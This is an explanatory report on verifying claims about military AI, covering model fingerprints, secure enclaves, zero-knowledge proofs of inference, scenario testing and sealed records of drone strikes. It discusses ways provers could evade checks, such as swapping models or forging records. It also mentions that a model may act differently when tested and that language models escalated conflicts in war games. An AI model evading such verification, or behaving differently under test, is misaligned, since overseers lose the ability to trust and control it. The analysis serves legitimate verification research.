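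*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) describes a test in which gamma rays passed through stand-in warheads made of uranium and plastic, then hit a foil that also contained uranium. Uranium in the warhead absorbs some of the gamma rays that would otherwise make the uranium in the foil glow. In a real inspection, only the host would know what was in the foil, so an inspector could measure the glow but not work out how much uranium the warhead contained. She could still compare two warheads, because identical ones should produce the same glow from the same foil.

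When the team replaced all the uranium with lead, the result differed from the template's by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations. The difference was 4.6 when they replaced half of it and 1.7 for a genuine object, so an alarm threshold of 3 would have classified every object correctly. Real warheads are thicker and would take longer to test. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a special facility costing about $5 million could test one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes from each angle, while the hardest plutonium design would take about five hours.

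In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slow neutrons to compare objects, with molybdenum and tungsten standing in for two isotopes of plutonium. Their method rejected objects with the wrong mixture after about five minutes of measurement each. It could not distinguish a cylinder from a box when the beam hit them head-on, but it could after the researchers turned the objects by 45 degrees. An inspector would therefore choose angles at random. The method suits only the pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, because the surrounding explosive blocks nearly all slow neutrons.

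Neither MIT method is strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector learns something about the warhead and the foil or filter combined. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of plutonium would hide the pit well enough that, as far as an inspector could tell, it might weigh anything from nothing to more than the amount needed for a nuclear explosion.

They also propose a way for the host to check the equipment for tampering. The inspectors supply *n* identical copies, and the host picks two to keep and takes the rest apart. If the inspectors had tampered with two copies, the chance that the host would keep exactly those two is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. The same method could work for other equipment that is cheap enough to destroy and simple enough for a search to find the tampering.

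The newest system in this line, described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), was designed to be simple. It replaces the computer with about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to test or X-ray. The circuit counts neutrons in two agreed energy ranges, only one of which uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and displays each count on a row of lights. Only 15 parts carry the raw signal. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

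Kowitt and colleagues have not tested the circuit on plutonium or on objects with the wrong shape, and they leave open how the two sides would check the detector, the cables and the neutron source. They report that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have developed their own zero-knowledge scheme, building on the same line of work. But no state has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear warhead.

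### Who vouches for the template

These comparisons show only that two objects match. If the template is a fake, every similar fake will pass. In 2011, Britain and Norway discussed a version of this with other governments as the "initialization problem", or how to establish that an object entering the system is what its owner claims.

The usual proposal is to take the template from a weapon in service. Inspectors would arrive at a missile base without warning, pick a missile at random and remove a warhead, which both sides would then guard together. This relies on the host's interest in keeping real warheads on its missiles, since keeping dummies there in case inspectors came would weaken its deterrent. Vavrek and colleagues still call the template an open question, because a full answer would require secret knowledge of how a country handles its warheads.

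The same reasoning is much weaker for AI. If inspectors picked a drone at random from a front-line unit and treated its software as the template, that software could be what the unit was using that day and still be poor evidence of what the unit would use in combat. A state loses little by loading compliant software in peacetime if its technicians can replace it in minutes when a war starts.

Inspectors also need to know more about a template when it is an AI model. A warhead taken from a missile is very probably real, which is all they need to know about it. A model taken from a drone is real too, but before it could serve as a template, someone would have to test whether it waits for a human to approve a strike.

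### Comparing AI models

Once both sides accept a template, comparing it with other models is far easier than comparing warheads. A fingerprint shows whether two files are identical, with no neutron beam and no practical chance of a false match. If the model files on 500 drones have the same fingerprint as a tested model, all 500 are copies of it.

Fingerprints can reveal that a military's model is an unaltered copy of a public one, which the military might want to hide. A rival can compute the public model's fingerprint and see that the two match. The host can prevent this by using commitments instead, with the same secret number added to every file. Two commitments will still match only if both the files and the numbers are the same.

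The device that reads the file would raise the same mistrust that hindered information barriers. If a drone reported its own fingerprint, its owner could program it to send the expected one whatever software it was running. An external device could be fairly simple, and the host could take apart most of the copies, as with the MIT equipment. But if a drone had two memory chips, the device might read one while the drone ran software from the other.

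Unlike the neutron tests, exact comparison also can't allow for harmless differences. Genuine warheads of the same design differ slightly in age and manufacture, but a physical test can tolerate small differences because they hardly affect what the weapon is. Engel and Danagoulian's modelling suggests that their test would tolerate differences of less than a millimetre in a pit. With software, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. One altered value might decide whether a drone waits for approval, while thousands of others might change nothing that matters to the agreement. The verifier can't tell from a mismatched fingerprint which kind of change was made. A looser comparison that accepted any model very similar to the template might miss a dangerous change.

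A verifier could avoid templates by measuring the forbidden property directly, as the neutron detector did for the SS-20. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use that detector as their example and argue that AI has nothing comparable. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Until they do, a verifier who relies on fingerprints will need a newly tested template whenever the software changes, which means new tests every week for a military that updates its drones weekly.

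## Testing a secret AI model

Matching fingerprints can show that 500 drones carry the same model, but the verifier still has to test what that model does. The prover won't hand over the model for testing, because a rival with a copy could experiment on it to find ways to fool it. The verifier also keeps its questions secret before the test, since the prover could otherwise train the model to get just those questions right.

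Suppose a government claims that the AI system advising its air-defence crews never recommends firing at an aircraft that is sending a civilian identification code. The verifier writes 3,000 scenarios, and the model must answer each with "fire" or "hold". The model and the scenarios can both stay secret if the test runs on a machine that neither side can look inside, such as a protected part of a chip or a sealed data centre. The government could also run the test on its own computers and prove mathematically that the answers came from the agreed model.

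### An enclave that signs the result

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. It can produce an attestation, which is a signed report stating what code it is running. The signature comes from a secret key inside the hardware, and anyone can check it with the manufacturer's public key. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test around enclaves for AI developers and auditors who don't trust each other. Between two states it would work like this:

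1. The enclave starts from software that both sides have read. It creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a file for it, and a private key, which never leaves it.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint of that software and the public key. Both sides check the signature.
3. The prover encrypts its model and sends it in. The verifier does the same with its scenarios and the program that marks the answers.
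4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the scenarios and releases one overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the scenarios and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's enclaves and a small public language model, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave had to use an ordinary processor, so the model handled only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. At that speed, 3,000 scenarios of 1,000 tokens each would take 19 days. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. (The paper's figure of 21.7 compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.)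 Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on AI chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

The model also had to be compressed because of memory limits. The compressed version scored 51.4 percent on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version. A military would therefore need to test the same compressed version it uses.

Both sides have to trust the company that made the hardware. If it holds the signing keys, it could forge a report, and its home government might be able to make it do so. China would have little reason to accept an attestation from Amazon about an American model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the result more believable but increases the risk of a leak, since breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the model.

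Someone also has to house the machine containing the enclave, which gives them physical access to it. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the enclave on its H100 chip protects against. Governments have laboratories that can carry out such attacks. A prover who kept the machine might read the scenarios or forge a passing result, and a verifier who kept it might steal the model.

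### A data centre that both sides build

The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues proposed for checking computing records could also host a test. The two governments would order identical computers from several makers, and each would pick some at random to take apart. They would install the rest in a shielded building with no outside connection, and guards from both countries would watch the doors. The prover would bring its model on an encrypted drive, and the verifier would bring its scenarios. A program that both sides had read would compute a commitment to the model, run the scenarios and display "pass" or "fail". Everyone would then watch the drives and memory being shredded.

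Neither side has to rely on a manufacturer's signature in this test. But as with earlier information barriers, no search can check modern chips completely. A hidden recorder would do little harm if only a single word left the building and everything else was shredded. A hidden switch that makes every model pass is a bigger risk for the verifier. To guard against that, the two sides could run the same test on American and Chinese chips and compare the answers.

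The comparison is difficult because AI models normally use rounded decimal arithmetic. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that results then vary with the software and the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that one changed word can alter everything after it. A version of the model that used only whole numbers would give identical answers on both kinds of chip.

The model would run at ordinary speed, so the computing would be cheap. Most of the cost would be for the building, the guards and single-use hardware. No rival states have built such a centre, and Harack and colleagues expect comparable schemes to take five years of serious effort. Fujimoto and Benz call a computing system that every country trusts with sensitive measurements "an unprecedented technical and diplomatic challenge".

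### A proof in place of a trusted machine

With a zero-knowledge proof, the model never leaves the prover's computers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a developer commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

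In the air-defence test, the prover first publishes a commitment to its model. The verifier then sends the scenarios, and the prover returns the answers with a proof that the committed model produced them. A model's calculation is a very long series of multiplications, additions and table look-ups. To make the proof, the prover turns this series into equations, much as Cheesecloth does with a software attack, and shows in zero knowledge that they all hold.

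In this arrangement, unlike with an enclave, the prover sees the scenarios because it needs them to run the model. It sees them too late to change the committed model, but it can train the next version on them, so the verifier has to write new scenarios for every test. The prover also learns from the old scenarios what worries the verifier.

These proofs were impractical until recently. The best-known early system, zkLLM from 2024, took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and another 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *DiFR* (2025). A model makes one such pass for each token it writes. The table compares zkLLM with three systems from 2026, but the times are only a rough guide because the systems ran on different hardware.

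| System | Model | Time to prove | Does the proof hide the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds for one proof | It is meant to, but part of the argument is unfinished |

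FlashProve suits the air-defence test well. By default, each proof covers only the one token that comes after a text of up to 1,024 tokens, which is enough for "fire" or "hold". At the speed Solberg gives for one H100 chip, 3,000 full-length scenarios would take a little under eight hours. This is still a lot of computing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same text. For the small image-recognition models that a weapon might carry, noze cites a preprint that gives 2.2 seconds per image on one processor core, for a model with 15 million parameters. The preprint doesn't describe the experiment, and the images were tiny.

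Methods that need less computing give up some secrecy or reliability, and a military test needs both. The scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM, but each proof exposes some of the model's parameters. FlashProve-Next checks a random sample of the calculation. On its default settings, a cheat could skip just under half the computing, or replace just under half the words, and still pass. That may be good enough to catch a company serving a cheaper model than it advertised, but not to verify a claim that one wrong "fire" would refute.

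With a proof, neither side has to trust a chip maker or a guard, but both have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove that their protocol is sound and hides the model. They have tested the programs that implement the protocol but have not proved them correct, and errors in a program let Trail of Bits forge a proof against Google's system.

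FlashProve and Sable also prove statements about whole-number versions of a model. The most likely next token differs between FlashProve's version and the original in 7 to 9 percent of positions, and between Sable's version and the original in about 14 percent for its main test model. A proof about the whole-number version is therefore weak evidence about the original, so the prover would have to deploy the whole-number version. The loss in performance looks tolerable. Solberg's version scored 81.8 percent on the general-knowledge benchmark that Schnabl and colleagues used, compared with 83.2 percent for the original, and wrote text at 79 to 109 percent of the speed of a standard compressed version.

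### What the results give away

A "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. An exact score out of 3,000 can carry nearly 12 bits. A list of which scenarios the model failed can carry 3,000 bits, and would help an adversary beat the system.

A verifier who can keep running tests can piece together secret details from small results. Even if the verifier sees only total scores, it could run 100 scenarios, then the same 100 plus one more, and subtract the totals to get the result of the extra scenario. By changing an aircraft's speed or height slightly each time, it could find the exact point at which the model switches from "hold" to "fire", just as repeated yes-or-no answers would reveal the weight of a secret piece of plutonium. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance, requiring a minimum number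 of new scenarios in each test and releasing only a pass or fail.

A pass reveals little because it confirms what the prover has already claimed, but a rival may learn from a failure that the system has a weakness worth looking for. The prover will probably run thousands of its own scenarios first and submit the model only if it expects a pass. This would make failures rare in official tests, but the prover would also have fixed some faults before anyone else saw them.

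The marking program could also leak secrets. If the verifier wrote it and the prover couldn't read it, the program could copy some of the model's parameters into the last digits of the score. The prover should therefore read the program before the test, while the scenarios stay hidden, and the score should have no unnecessary digits.

Proofs can also leak information about the model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the whole model. FlashProve's commitment stays safe for at most 688,127 batches. Song points out that missing proofs can leak information too. If a military runs the original model but produces proofs for a whole-number version, the two will sometimes disagree, and then even an honest prover can't give one. Whether they disagree depends on the model's hidden calculations, so a rival who sends enough questions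 can learn about those calculations from which proofs are missing.

### When only an outsider can judge the answer

A program can check whether a model answered "fire", but other claims need a test or an expert outside the computer. Only a flight trial can show that guidance software hits its target, and it may take a lawyer to decide whether an AI's advice on the laws of war is sound. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that a prover can't always show that its secret would satisfy such a test or expert without revealing the secret to the verifier.

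An example from drug research illustrates the proof. A company claims to know a molecule that passes all of a laboratory's tests. Anyone may ask the laboratory about a molecule, but only by giving its full structure, and there are far too many molecules to try them all. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise follow the honest procedure exactly. The verifier would then receive the same messages that an honest company would send if those results were real, and could discover the pretence only by asking the laboratory about that molecule. Any procedure that reliably catches the cheat must therefore reveal the cheat's molecule to the verifier, so it would also reveal an honest company's molecule.

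The result holds even if both sides are allowed to compute for far longer than the original task takes, and even if the verifier is allowed to learn part of the secret but can't recover all of it. It also covers debate, a proposed way to supervise advanced AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

The proof rules out a method that works for every claim of this kind. Methods may still exist for particular claims, especially because the proof treats the laboratory's results as independent random bits, while real test results follow patterns that a cleverer procedure might use. The proof doesn't affect the 3,000 air-defence scenarios, because scoring them requires no outside judge.

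Chiesa and colleagues also found a way around their result. If the laboratory signs each answer, the prover can collect the signed answers and prove in zero knowledge that they support its claim, so the verifier never has to ask about the secret. For guidance software, a neutral test range could fly the missile and sign the outcome. The range's staff would see the weapon perform, and both governments would have to trust the range to sign only genuine results and protect its signing key.

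### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

After a model passes the test, the verifier needs to know that the data centre advising the air-defence crews is running that same model. Unlike a weapon's computers, the data centre's machines stay where monitors can reach them.

In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that serves users computes the fingerprint of any model loaded into it and stops if the fingerprint doesn't match that of the tested model. It then signs each reply together with the fingerprint, the question and the test result. This would cover every reply, but both sides would still have to trust the enclave.

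With zero-knowledge proofs, the prover could reuse the commitment from the test. Proving every reply would take a huge amount of computing, but proving a random sample may be enough. The prover would commit to each question and answer as it occurred, and the verifier would later choose which ones the prover had to prove. If another model had written 1 percent of the replies, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A prover that switched models for only one hour during a crisis might well escape detection.

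The two sides could also rerun the sampled questions in their shared data centre and compare the answers. Rounding makes exact comparison unreliable, but *TOPLOC* describes a check that tolerates small differences. As a model runs, the software stores a 258-byte summary of its intermediate calculations for every 32 tokens. In tests on several kinds of chip, checks using these summaries detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The checker needs the model, so the comparison would have to take place inside the shared data centre.

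A commitment to the model file alone isn't enough, because the same file may behave quite differently under new hidden instructions. One line telling it to treat civilian codes as fake could invalidate the test results. Song's commitment therefore also covers those instructions, number formats and the rule for choosing each word, though FlashProve doesn't check the word-choice rule.

Chips that can run only approved models would prevent a switch. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists them among 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research, along with repeated tests to detect unexplained gains in ability. Scher warns that some of the 28 are not ready for use. Any method the two sides chose would cover only the data centres that the prover had declared.

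### What a passed test shows

If a model gives the wrong answer in a fraction *p* of scenarios, its chance of answering 3,000 independent scenarios correctly is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent. A verifier who sees no wrong answers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that *p* is below about 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials.

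A 0.1 percent limit on the failure rate is much weaker than the claim that the model *never* recommends firing at such an aircraft. If the system assessed 50,000 civilian flights a month, a failure rate just under the limit would mean nearly 50 recommendations a month to shoot one down. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the verifier would need 3 million scenarios without a failure. FlashProve would take about 320 days to prove the answers on one chip, or just over three days on a hundred. Writing 3 million different scenarios might be harder than proving the answers.

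The stories have to differ in more than names and numbers. If the verifier wrote 30 stories and made 100 versions of each by changing only those details, the model might fail on all the versions of a story or none. In the worst case, the test would contain only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be close to 10 percent.

The rule also covers only conditions like those in the test. Tests based on peacetime traffic would be weak evidence of how the model would perform on a night when half the radars were down and airliners were fleeing a war zone. An enemy makes this worse because it can look for the rare inputs that cause a failure and produce them on purpose. A model may also perform differently when someone is testing it.

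A single failure would disprove a claim that the model "never" fails. If the agreement set a maximum failure rate instead, one failure in 3,000 tests would raise the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate to about 0.16 percent.

### What nuclear inspectors could measure

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has nothing comparable to the neutron detector, whose readings trained experts could check against an objective standard. They argue that no such method can detect a harmful AI decision before it happens. They cite war-game simulations in which language models escalated conflicts suddenly and unpredictably, and conclude that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make a catastrophic decision.

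But the neutron detector could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without measuring harm, because physics guaranteed the link between its reading and the number of warheads. Experts on both sides can check a fingerprint or a zero-knowledge proof just as objectively. AI lacks a dependable link between what they can measure and the behaviour they fear. A narrow claim, such as that a certain file gave certain answers, doesn't need that link, so the objection has little force against it. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a model won't escalate a war, because no finite set of answers guarantees the next one.

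Fujimoto and Benz's partial answer is to measure computing power. They suggest that the amount of compute may track particular dangers more closely in military systems than in general-purpose AI, and propose experiments to find out. If they are right, measuring compute could help verify claims about some military AI without disclosing the systems, as the neutron count did for missiles. Small targeting programs are an obvious difficulty because they need little compute.

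### How much assurance auditors can give now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels to describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit of an AI company. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge one system. Higher levels require them to take less on trust and to examine the whole organisation.

| Level | What it involves | Feasible in January 2026? |
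|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most thorough audits that AI companies currently undergo | Yes |
| 2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

A rival government would want something close to the fourth level because it fears that the prover will deceive it. The proofs that Anthropic and Solberg published in November address whether a given model produced a given answer. They don't show whether the company has another model or whether its managers follow their own rules.

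Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make even a sound audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

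## Showing what a weapon's AI can command and who gave the order

Monitors cannot stay beside a drone in use the way they can at a data centre. A state that says its drones fire only on an officer's order can support the claim by showing, before any fighting, that the design gives AI no way to fire the weapon. It can also keep evidence of who ordered each attack and reveal it later.

Harack and colleagues describe four ways a state could support its claims about a weapon's AI. Three rely on the weapon's design, by showing that the AI cannot fire the weapon, that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy, or that the installed model is one that passed a test. The fourth is to show that the state used the weapon within the rules. Each has its own obstacle, and all of them risk revealing something to an enemy about how to defeat the weapon.

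### Opening only the firing system

A drone contains separate systems for navigation, communications, fuel, targeting and firing, usually coordinated by an operating system. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes letting inspectors examine only the systems that matter to the agreement. He calls these verification zones and the closed systems quarantine zones. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI and check whether it could send a command to a verification zone.

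Suppose inspectors want to know whether a drone can release a bomb without a human order. The fuel system, the navigation software and the operating system stay closed to them. They read the software that controls the bomb release and trace every connection that could carry a command to it. If any connection comes from a closed part, even a fuel gauge, the drone fails. It passes if every command starts with a person and comes from open parts that contain no AI.

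Designers can separate the parts by leaving out the wires between them, or they can send all commands through a checkpoint. The checkpoint is a short program that might accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject an instruction to fire from it. Inspectors can read the whole program, which is impossible with a large AI model.

The link to the officer is the hardest part to clear. An order arrives by radio, and if the closed operating system handles it on the way to the bomb release, AI in that system could have invented it. To prevent this, the officer's console could digitally sign each order with a secret key, and the checkpoint would release the bomb only if the signature was valid. The closed software could then lose or delay an order but not forge one. Each order would also need a serial number, so that the drone couldn't reuse an old order, and the target's coordinates,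 so that it couldn't apply the order to something else. For a moving target, though, the closed software would still decide what the weapon follows.

An inspection of the drone also cannot show that a person is operating the console. Harack and colleagues point out that a remote computer could send the order to fire. They think the rule would still restrict the weapon, because the drone would have to stay in contact with that computer and an enemy can jam radio links. However, drones that communicate through a trailing optical fibre avoid this jamming.

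The main obstacle to this route is that even a narrow inspection of the hardware would probably reveal things unrelated to the agreement. A neutral inspector would reduce that risk without removing it. Inspectors would also have to repeat the process across all drones of the same type. An enemy that had read the checkpoint's software could look for an error that would stop the drone from firing. Mittelsteadt accepts that more openness brings more risk of hacking, and that most current weapons are too interconnected to divide this way. He expects militaries to make the change gradually, as they replace old systems.

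### Chips and computing power

Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of reading software. This reveals less, because someone looking at a circuit board can't see the details of a chip's design. Mittelsteadt suggests it as a first check, because AI probably does not control a firing system that has no AI chip and no connection to a part that might have one.

The evidence is weaker for small drones. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers a missing AI chip strong evidence that a drone cannot act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious because ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly, and a small drone may not need anything faster. Kallenborn's example of hobbyists who built self-aiming paintball guns supports the cautious view. Finding an AI chip doesn't prove that a drone can act autonomously either, since the drone may use the chip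 to process images while a person chooses every target.

A state could go further and show that a drone's processor, memory, internal data links or power supply are inadequate for full autonomy. This is the second of the Oxford routes, and it is weak because the amount of computing needed for autonomy keeps changing. Suppose a program needs 10 billion calculations a second to find and attack a vehicle unaided, and two governments limit their drones to 2 billion. If programmers halve the requirement every year, drones that comply with the limit will be able to run the program in a little over two years. An enemy that knows a drone's computing power might also work out how many decoys would overwhelm it.

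### The software update problem

An owner can easily change a weapon's software after an inspection. Harack and colleagues call this the "software update problem", and it is the main obstacle to proving that the installed model is the one that was tested. Both sides could test a model in a data centre, but they would then have to show that a particular weapon runs it.

Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a device that occasionally computes a fingerprint of the drone's software and transmits it to the verifier. Few militaries would allow this in combat, though, because a transmission could give away the drone's position. He also suggests a sensor that monitors the faint electromagnetic signals computers give off as they run. It would learn the drone's normal pattern and report deviations from it. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 percent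 of the time. But ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers all change the signals, and a drone's AI may produce different patterns as it processes different scenes. Harack and colleagues doubt that anyone yet knows whether the method would work on a weapon whose owner was trying to fool the sensor.

They consider another design less speculative, though no one is known to have built it:

1. In a workshop that both sides have checked, technicians load the tested model into the drone's computer and confirm its fingerprint.
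2. The computer encrypts the model with a key that exists only inside that computer.
3. Inspectors record the fingerprint of the encrypted file.
4. At a later inspection, or if someone recovers the wreckage, they compute the fingerprint again. A match shows that the encrypted file is unchanged, and nobody has had to read the model.

The key could come from tiny manufacturing differences in a mesh around the chip. Breaking the mesh or cutting the power would destroy the key, so an enemy that captured the drone could not decrypt the model. Since each drone would have its own key, the same model would produce a different fingerprint on each. A state with 10,000 drones would have to put 10,000 computers through the workshop, and inspectors would still need to check that none of the drones had a second computer.

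A licensed chip would be stricter, because it would run only models with an approved licence. A chip and a model that worked only with each other would be the strictest option. That would stop the owner from switching models, but it would also block every legitimate update, and an army whose drones encounter a new kind of jamming wants new software within days. Harack and colleagues estimate very roughly that the hardware for tying models to devices would take several years of focused work, if it is feasible at all.

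A model may change even if nobody replaces it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) notes that military AI can change its behaviour in response to new inputs and that its performance can deteriorate after deployment. If a model kept learning in the field, its fingerprint would change. Freezing the model would prevent this, but the model might then make more mistakes as the enemy changed its vehicles and camouflage.

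### Sealing a record of every attack

The last of the four routes concerns the weapon's use, not its design. A chip could enforce simple rules on a weapon by shutting it down when it breaks them. Consumer satellite-navigation receivers already work this way, switching off above a certain speed or height so that nobody can use them to guide a missile. But armies are unlikely to accept weapons that might switch themselves off in battle, and a weapon's owner can study the chip's rules and find ways around them.

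Records interfere less with fighting. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and other experts, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to seal them. They thought it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, but an agreement could require a person to order every attack, and inspectors could use the sealed records to check afterwards whether someone had. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to verify because bomb racks and gun mounts are visible, but *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) points out that about 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon.

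Under the scheme, the state keeps a full record of each attack, and fingerprints of that record are stored in "glass boxes", so called because both sides know exactly how they work.

| | At the operator's console | On the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The state keeps | The images the operator saw, film of the operator's hands and screen, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander | Data from the weapon around the time it fired |
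| The glass box stores | A fingerprint of that record and the time of the order | A fingerprint of the weapon's data, the time of firing, and a copy of the console's fingerprint |

If an officer orders a strike at 14:03:10, the console's glass box stores the time and a fingerprint of the record, and sends a copy of the fingerprint to the weapon over the communications link. The weapon's box records that the weapon fired two seconds after the order. If the weapon had fired without an earlier order, or had never received the console's fingerprint, the state would have to explain why. The operator and commander would each carry a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon wouldn't work without these keys.

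Inspectors would visit periodically to download the fingerprints and check the boxes. The fingerprints act as commitments even without a random number, since nobody could guess a whole video. Gubrud and Altmann originally wanted the state to open a record when there was enough evidence of an illegal attack. Altmann later added opening records selected at random. He suggests waiting to open a record until it no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

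A thief who stole the inspectors' database could learn how many attacks a state had made and when, from the times stored with the fingerprints. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the fingerprints themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest sending commitments in daily or weekly batches. A state could combine the fingerprints in pairs, compute a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeat this until one was left, then send the verifier only that one. To open one record out of 1,024, it would supply the record and ten fingerprints from the earlier steps, from which the verifier could recompute the final one. Blank entries could make every batch the same size. Months later, the state would open the blanks, and the verifier would choose which of the other records to have opened.

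Many drones destroy themselves when they attack, so inspectors couldn't recover a box from them. Altmann would have such a drone send its data just before impact to the control station, which would compute both fingerprints. This weakens the evidence because the weapon's record no longer comes from a separate machine, so a state that controlled the station could fabricate both the weapon's record and the station's.

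The scheme also needs exceptions. Gubrud and Altmann would allow automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells when people are too slow to respond, provided an operator supervises them. An agreement would have to define the exceptions narrowly, because some guns that shoot down missiles can also fire at people.

Altmann expects the added cost to be negligible, since armies already record attacks by remotely controlled weapons. Letting inspectors examine the records is harder, because a film of a strike may show how well a sensor works, how a unit fights, and who belongs to it. Harack and colleagues would like a computer to check the records without showing them to anyone, but they expect that turning legal rules into tests a computer can apply will be extremely hard. Until that is possible, human inspectors will also learn things unrelated to compliance.

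### How many records to open

If a fraction *p* of the records break the rule, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This assumes that the state has made many more than *n* attacks.

| Share of records that break the rule | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 percent | About 300 |
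| 1 in 1,000 | 26 percent | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 percent | About 30,000 |

Random sampling can therefore expose repeated violations but will probably miss an isolated one. That may be good enough for a rule about ordinary drone strikes, because a state that lets AI choose one target in a hundred gains some speed but runs a high risk of discovery. For a weapon that could start a war, however, the isolated violation matters most.

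Inspectors are more likely to find a violation if they check suspicious attacks instead of random ones. Altmann would look for drones that reacted faster than a person could, or swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. If ten of a state's 10,000 attacks broke the rule, opening 300 records at random would give a 26 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If outside evidence narrowed the search to 100 suspicious attacks that included five of the ten, opening 30 of those records at random would raise the chance to 84 percent. The state would expose a tenth as many records, but a rival could abuse its right to choose by asking for those most useful to its intelligence service.

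### Staged records and empty clicks

A sealed record may still have been false from the start. A state could let AI choose the target and fire while other software combined the drone's real images with film of a soldier's hands. The time stamps make this harder, because the forger has to finish the record before the weapon fires. This protection was stronger in 2013 than it is today, because software can now generate realistic video.

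Forgeries also make sampling less effective. If 1 percent of the records are forged and inspectors recognise only one forgery in ten, they can detect a violation in 0.1 percent of the records. A sample of 300 then gives them a 26 percent chance of catching the state, compared with 95 percent if they recognised every forgery.

Gubrud and Altmann reply in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that sealed records need not be the only check. Inspectors would also visit the places where a state develops, tests, makes and keeps its remotely operated weapons, and rival intelligence services would look for any large secret programme. They conclude that no state would find the uncertain military benefits worth the risk of discovery. That is plausible for a long peacetime programme involving thousands of people, but a government that believes it is losing a war may worry much less about being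 caught later.

Battlefield evidence provides another check. A wrecked drone found where the state recorded no attack suggests that a record is missing. Kallenborn says that a drone with no means of receiving orders probably acted autonomously. He adds that flight logs and images recovered from wreckage may show what a drone did, but warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. A large swarm doesn't prove autonomy, because people may have programmed each drone to follow a fixed route.

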